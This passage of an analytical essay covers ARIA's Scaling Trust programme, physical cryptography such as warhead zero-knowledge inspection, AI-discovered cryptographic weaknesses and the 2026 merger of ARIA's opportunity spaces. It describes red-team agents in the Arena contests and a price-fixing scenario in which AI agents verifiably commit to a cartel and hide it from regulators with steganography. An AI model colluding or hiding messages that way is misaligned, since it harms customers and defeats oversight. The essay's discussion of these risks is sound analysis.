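This is the list's clearest example of formal reasoning extended to a physical material. The team specified what an attacker can do with the vial and proved the vault secure under those assumptions. The proof fails if someone learns to sequence the whole mixture from a few molecules, as developers of single-molecule protein sequencing hope to do. *An Introduction to Protein Cryptography*, a 2025 paper by Tirmazi and colleagues that Obadia also lists, still describes building such a system in the laboratory as an open problem.

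### Checking a warhead without learning its design

An arms inspector needs to know that a warhead awaiting dismantlement is real, but its owner can't reveal the design. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof. A source fires neutrons through the warhead into an array of detectors, which record each hit as a bubble in a gel. The bubble counts would normally form a picture that reveals the design, so the owner preloads the detectors with the negative of that picture.

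Suppose a genuine warhead adds 300 bubbles at one position and 800 at another. The owner secretly preloads 700 and 200, so after the test the inspector finds about 1,000 bubbles at every position. A fake that adds 400 bubbles at the first position gives 1,100, and the inspector notices. The random variation is the same as for a plain count of 1,000, so it reveals nothing about the warhead.

The owner could cheat by preloading 600 to suit the fake. To prevent this, the owner prepares two supposedly identical sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses which goes behind the suspect item and which behind a reference warhead. A doctored set has at least an even chance of ending up behind the reference warhead, where the total comes out wrong. After ten rounds, a cheating owner has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of going undetected.

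The method works only if the reference warhead is genuine. The inspector might choose one at random from a deployed missile, but that depends on access and custody, which no detector can ensure. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues tested the method on arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes. Researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy described a related scheme in 2025 that uses a neural network trained on simulated warheads. Both governments would have to inspect the network as well.

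### From the object to the record

The question marks in Obadia's diagram don't reliably show which technologies exist. "Genetic watermarking?" has one, although Craig Venter's institute wrote watermarks into the genome of a living bacterium in 2010. Neither "Quantum Money" nor "Verifiable Manufacturing" is in use, but both appear without one. The question mark in "Tamper-proof materials?" is justified, because Pappu's drilled token revealed damage but didn't prevent it. CRISPR is a gene-editing tool, and the diagram doesn't specify what a user of "Verifiable CRISPR?" would verify. Sequencing a sample of edited cells can confirm the intended change in that sample, but not that every cell in the patient has that change and no other.

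The main difficulty is linking an object to its digital record, a problem Obadia concedes, and the examples fail to solve it in different ways. A chip fingerprint on a medicine box identifies only the chip, so if someone replaces the tablets, the chip will still give every correct response. Relying on the bank's list of responses also means trusting whoever first measured the token and recorded it as genuine.

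Quantum money and the protein vault avoid the problem because the secret is inside the object, and nobody needs to know anything else about it. The warhead test comes closer to what a patient needs, since it measures the object itself. A pharmacy could likewise compare how a printed tablet and an approved tablet absorb light. But a match would cover only the properties the instrument measures, and a counterfeiter would look for a cheaper tablet with the same reading. Tests can make such a tablet less likely, but no proof can rule it out.

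### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. The weaknesses don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both will move most of their systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

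The announcement supports part of Obadia's argument, since years of expert scrutiny had missed the weaknesses. Computational hardness is a judgement about what attackers can work out, and AI has quickly changed that judgement. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no production system uses.

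Even the new standards have lost a little of their security margin. In separate work published on 30 November, Anthropic found a quantum attack on lattices, the grid-like mathematical structures behind two of the standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, estimates that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions, well above the number for older attacks, which are already impractical. But the group expects the method to improve. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run.

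None of this makes physics the obvious replacement. CIRG recommends cryptography based on more varied mathematics, combinations of schemes that don't share a weakness, and systems that let engineers replace a broken scheme quickly. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) also argues that the foundations are holding and that attacks help designers strengthen them. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption, but CIRG and the US authorities give similar advice. A software update can replace an algorithm on millions of computers, whereas fixing a flaw in physical tokens means recalling them.

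AI also threatens the physical tools. Machine-learning programs broke chip fingerprints long before the current AI models existed, and better ones will probably need fewer of a chip's responses to do so. AI can't help a forger copy an unknown quantum state, because the no-cloning theorem rules that out regardless of computing power. Even so, a bank issuing quantum money would keep its records on ordinary computers, and an attacker who broke the encryption on those records could read the state of every particle and make perfect copies of the notes.

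## How the scope narrowed to AI agents and was then widened in 2026

Version 1 left ARIA free to start with almost anything, from quantum banknotes to tamper-proof sensors. Within about three months, Obadia's team had chosen to start with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for someone, such as comparing suppliers or placing an order.

The programme's first event, a workshop on 13 and 14 October 2025, gave little sign of this choice. Of the eleven talks ARIA lists besides the introductions, at least seven dealt with hardware, robots, quantum data or physical measurement, and only one, on "multi-agent security", had a title about interactions among agents. But ARIA published its call for small exploratory projects the next day, and two of the four categories concerned agents. One was for games that would measure how well agents coordinate, and the other was for studies of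 the ethical risks of funding tools for agents. ARIA is unlikely to have drafted the call overnight, so the team had probably settled on agents before the workshop.

### The Scaling Trust thesis

ARIA published the programme thesis for Scaling Trust on 17 November 2025. Obadia wrote it with Nicola Greco, a cryptographer who advises the programme. The budget is nearly £50 million, around the middle of the range given in version 1.

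The thesis starts from Coasean transaction costs, named after the economist Ronald Coase, which are the costs of finding someone to deal with, negotiating terms and enforcing the agreement. Trust overhead overlaps with these costs, but ARIA now argues that AI is already "collapsing" them. In version 1, ARIA argued that markets fail to form because security tools are missing. It now expects agents to trade even without those tools, and sees the tools as a way to make the trade safe and allow more complicated deals. AI's role has also grown, from writing security protocols for people and companies in version 1 to also using the protocols itself, through agents, in Scaling Trust.

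ARIA argues for acting now because agents are becoming more capable, AI is controlling more machines, and advanced security tools are becoming practical, all at the same time. These tools include secure hardware, meaning chips that run a program in a protected area and can prove to outsiders which program is running. Secure hardware is faster than programmable cryptography but gives weaker guarantees, so ARIA suggests using it today for low-stakes interactions and reserving the cryptography for high-stakes ones that are simple or can tolerate the extra computation.

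The thesis also makes the political argument that version 1 lacked, that one company's platform should not control everyone's dealings. ARIA wants agents to make contracts "without intermediaries". Kairos.fm's *Unbrokered Agent Coordination w/ Alex Obadia* (2026), an interview published that November, introduces the subject in similar terms, describing agents that negotiate deals, share information and coordinate with physical systems, all with little human involvement.

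The programme divides an agent's work into four steps. The printed medicine from version 1 can illustrate them:

1. The patient's agent works out what its user wants. She will prove that she has a prescription, for example, but won't share the rest of her medical record.
2. It negotiates with the pharmacy's agent until they have rules that both sides accept.
3. A "security reasoner" turns those rules into a protocol, perhaps a zero-knowledge proof that a licensed doctor signed the prescription.
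4. The agent reports to the patient, with evidence that it followed the protocol.

Even if all four steps go perfectly, the tablet could still contain the wrong drug. Agents can agree to rely on a physical check only after someone has invented it.

ARIA separates coordination from the problems of making agents intelligent and making them act on their users' wishes (alignment). It argues that work on coordination can begin even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents. This is reasonable for the other side of a deal, because cryptographers already design protocols for participants who may cheat. It is less convincing for the user's own agent. If the patient's agent misunderstands her and offers the pharmacy her full record, encryption will protect the record in transit but won't stop the pharmacy from receiving information it shouldn't have.

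### What survived of the physical programme

Fourteen exploratory projects ran from December 2025 to February 2026. Judging by their titles, at least half had a physical side, including projects on molecular memory, supply-chain data, industrial infrastructure and robots. None of the titles mentions ethics or risk, although the call had a category for them. Each project was capped at £20,000, so together they cost no more than £280,000, about 0.6% of the programme's budget.

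The second version of the thesis appeared on 10 February 2026, the month the projects ended. ARIA described it as broadly the same as the first, but several changes affected the physical side.

| | November 2025 thesis | February 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Research areas | Formal AI security, game theory for agents, "nature" cryptography | Formal AI security, generative security, "nature" cryptography |
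| Suggested tests of a single skill | Five on physical systems, among others | One of six on physical systems |
| Main measure of success | Agents match or beat people at coordinating on cyber-physical tasks | Real-world demonstrations, evidence that the tools are trustworthy, and adoption |
| Topics outside the programme | A list including agent identity and regulation | No list; ARIA left this to the funding call |

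"Generative security" is the study of how agents can design and check their own protocols. It developed from version 1's third belief, that AI would write protocols on demand. It replaced game theory, which moved to an appendix.

"Nature" cryptography is ARIA's name for security tools based on physical and biological properties, the subject of version 1's second belief. ARIA kept it but gave it a more practical justification. In the November text, ARIA described an opportunity to start a new field. In the February text, it asked how an agent could verify that a sensor reading is authentic, that a factory did what it claimed or that nobody has tampered with a biological sample. These are the same questions as in version 1, now framed around an agent. But the subject had taken up much of the founding document, and it was now one of three areas within one of the programme's three tracks. ARIA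 gave no separate budget for it in either thesis.

In February ARIA also added four examples of contracts between agents, two of which raise physical problems that are easy to miss. In one, a delivery vehicle's agent pays residents' agents a small pollution fee for entering their street. The agents could settle on a price of £0.02 instantly, but they would need a sensor that neither the driver nor the residents could fool. In the other, a borrower shares a financial history with a lender and receives cryptographic proof that the lender has deleted it. Cryptography alone can't prove that, because the lender could have copied the file first. The lender would have to use hardware that never releases the data and that the borrower trusts. Quantum states might work better because nobody can copy them. Dar Gilboa of Google Quantum AI had spoken at the workshop about data that its recipient can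 use only once.

### The Arena

The programme's first track is the Arena, a series of open competitions with a multi-million-pound prize fund. The second pays for open-source tools and the third for fundamental research.

In an Arena challenge, each agent receives a task and a set of security rules, then deals with agents built by other teams. It earns one score for completing the task and another for following the rules. An agent can't win by refusing to share any information, because it would leak no secrets but fail its task. "Red teams" enter agents whose only goal is to make the others break their rules.

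One suggested challenge gives each agent a private list and asks the agents to find the entries they share. They lose points if any of them learns more than that. Suppose two clinics want to identify the patients they have in common. Their agents could use the same public function to turn each name into a large number h. The first agent raises its numbers to a secret power a, and the second raises its own to a secret power b. They exchange the results, and each applies its secret power to the numbers it received. A shared name then gives the same result on both sides, because

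(hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ

The agents do this in a kind of arithmetic where nobody knows a fast way to recover a or b, so the other names look like random numbers. ARIA wouldn't tell the agents about this method, because the challenge tests whether they realise that cryptography would help and use it correctly. Even a correct answer doesn't stop a clinic from adding the name of someone it has never treated and finding out whether that person attends the other clinic. This weakness is similar to version 1's problem with physical facts.

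The longer challenges are more physical. In one, robots build an object from parts supplied by sellers who may be dishonest. In another, rescue teams map a disaster site while some of their robots report false information. ARIA wants to eventually pick one such challenge as the programme's "North Star".

ARIA plans a detailed simulation alongside a physical test site so that teams can enter from anywhere in the world. A simulation is cheap and fair, but an attacker inside it can do only what its designers thought of. The November thesis had suggested a challenge in which attackers exploit differences between the simulation and the real world. The February examples don't include it, though ARIA says the list isn't final.

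### Could the tools help agents collude?

ARIA itself acknowledges in both theses that teaching agents cryptography could help misaligned agents or malicious people to "collude and cartelise against humans".

A price-fixing example with invented numbers illustrates the danger. Two pharmacies sell the same printed tablet. Each makes £50 a day if both charge a high price and £20 if both charge a low one. If only one cuts its price, it makes £80 and the other makes nothing. Each pharmacy therefore earns more by cutting its price, whatever the other does. Cartels often collapse for this reason, and members can't sue a cheat because courts won't enforce a price-fixing agreement.

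Under the heading "AI Advantage", ARIA lists several abilities that agents have and people mostly lack. Agents may be able to read each other's code and bind themselves verifiably to a future action. With those two abilities, each pharmacy's agent could commit to the high price for as long as the other's code did the same, which would remove the chance to cheat. So the abilities that would make honest contracts cheap could also make a cartel stable, even if courts refused to enforce it, because the agents would no longer need a court. Another ability on the list is steganography, hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one, which could keep the agreement from a regulator.

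ARIA has no specific answer to collusion between agents. It plans a board with members from universities, industry and civil society to decide on changes to the challenges, a register of incidents, and rewards for people who find flaws. Research would normally become public after 60 days, with delays for dangerous vulnerabilities. These are sensible precautions against leaks and software bugs, but they do little to prevent collusion. Under the planned scoring, two agents that fixed a price could both complete their tasks and follow all their security rules. The evidence each agent gives its user wouldn't help either, because the user profits from the fixed price. The Arena would need a score for harm to outsiders, such as the customers who pay the higher price.

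A more basic objection is that powerful AI systems should not act for people at all. Some AI safety researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, would rather build systems that only give advice. ARIA replies that agents are coming and will need trust infrastructure. That is a fair reason to study their security, although it doesn't justify making them better at secret communication.

### Fourteen spaces become seven

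On 3 August 2026 ARIA merged its 14 opportunity spaces into seven. According to The Sociable's *UK ARIA announces 7 research opportunities to hack humans, nature & climate* (2026), "Trust Everything, Everywhere" kept its name and absorbed two others, Mathematics for Safe AI and Collective Flourishing.

Fisher's main reason was that directors in separate spaces kept arriving at the same technologies and engineering problems. Broader spaces would let several directors work on related ideas and connect discoveries that might otherwise remain isolated. Fisher also wanted each space to describe a goal rather than a discipline or technique, as some of the old ones had.

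Mathematics for Safe AI fits this explanation well. Its £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, grew from the idea that an AI system's actions should come with a mathematical proof that they are safe enough. This approach requires a model of the relevant part of the world, a precise definition of "safe" and a program that checks the proof. Obadia and Greco relied on this work in November 2025, when they left most of the alignment problem to others and named Safeguarded AI as a close collaborator. The merger put the two programmes under one heading after the work had already been divided between them.

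Safeguarded AI had been changing too. David "davidad" Dalrymple, its former director, announced a departure in April 2026 and has since turned from formal verification towards moral realism and AI wisdom, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. Nora Ammann now directs a £20 million call within the programme, according to ARIA's *Empowering scientists to reach for the edge of the possible*. Three to six teams will receive roughly £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, and other teams will then attack it. The call applies the kind of formal security reasoning that version 1 recommended to the area where it already works best. Fisher did similar work at DARPA, leading a programme whose software kept hackers out of an unmanned helicopter during a test in 2017. The Sociable quotes Fisher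 choosing this space as the natural home for a programme of Fisher's own.

Collective Flourishing is a less obvious match. In *Collective Flourishing*, Wheeler (2025) argued that people lack the tools to understand a complicated world and steer it towards a future they would choose. ARIA's *Collective Flourishing* adds that groups need a way to negotiate "fragmented values into shared, actionable plans". Scaling Trust also involves negotiation, but two agents negotiating a delivery have fixed goals, while citizens deciding what their town should become may change their minds as they talk. ARIA says Collective Flourishing's remit continues "in full" and that the merger affected no active funding. But so far the merged space has only two programmes, Scaling Trust and Safeguarded AI, and both predate the merger.

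Directors in the first two cohorts began by defining a space, as Obadia did. Under the reorganisation, those in the third cohort, for which applications opened on 17 August, choose programmes within the seven spaces, so they can start looking for researchers on their first day. A space can now outlast the person who proposed it, which partly answers the complaint that ARIA depends too much on individuals. But ARIA's leadership and serving directors now decide on the spaces, and they are no easier for outsiders to question. The change may also make it harder for an applicant to propose a subject that nobody at ARIA has thought of, although Fisher says the agency will create new spaces when new frontiers emerge.

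### Version 2

Obadia and Ammann's version 2 came out on the day of the merger. In version 1, the problem was a trust overhead in cyber-physical markets. The abstract of version 2 doesn't mention markets. In it, ARIA calls trust "the bottleneck to collective flourishing" and asks for "scientific, technological, and institutional building blocks". The new goal is for humans and machines to "thrive together".

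Adding institutions fills a gap, because Version 1 barely covered the inspectors, courts and refund rules that make physical trade possible, and the November thesis had excluded regulation from the programme.

The bottleneck claim is harder to defend. In a factory, the bottleneck is the slowest stage, and speeding up any other stage doesn't raise output. If trust were the bottleneck to flourishing, cheaper energy or better medicine would achieve little until trust improved. Fisher listed several other limits in an announcement the same day, including AI's demand for energy, fragile supply chains and the strain on ecosystems.

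The narrower claim that trust is becoming the main obstacle to some kinds of trade is more defensible. Suppose a deal costs £10 to find, £20 to negotiate and £15 to verify, so that verification is a third of the total. If agents cut the first two costs by 90%, the total falls to £18 and verification makes up 83% of it. These numbers are invented, but they show how AI could make trust matter more without making anyone less honest. This argument about deals doesn't extend to "collective flourishing", which ARIA would have to define before anyone could say what was holding it back.

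The Sociable also quotes a passage from the new description about "hard trade-offs", such as security versus freedom and openness versus control. ARIA attributes them to constraints in today's technology and institutions, and says the right building blocks can "solve these tensions". Sometimes they can, as when a zero-knowledge proof of age satisfies both the shop and the customer. But if the police want to read a suspect's messages and the suspect objects, no protocol can satisfy both. Somebody has to decide between them, and better tools can only make that decision more precise, for example by limiting access to one person's messages for one week.

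The physical ambitions remain in the new space. The Sociable's examples include secure brain-to-brain communication, one-time memory sharing and "verifiable CRISPR". All three were already in version 1's diagram, each with a question mark.
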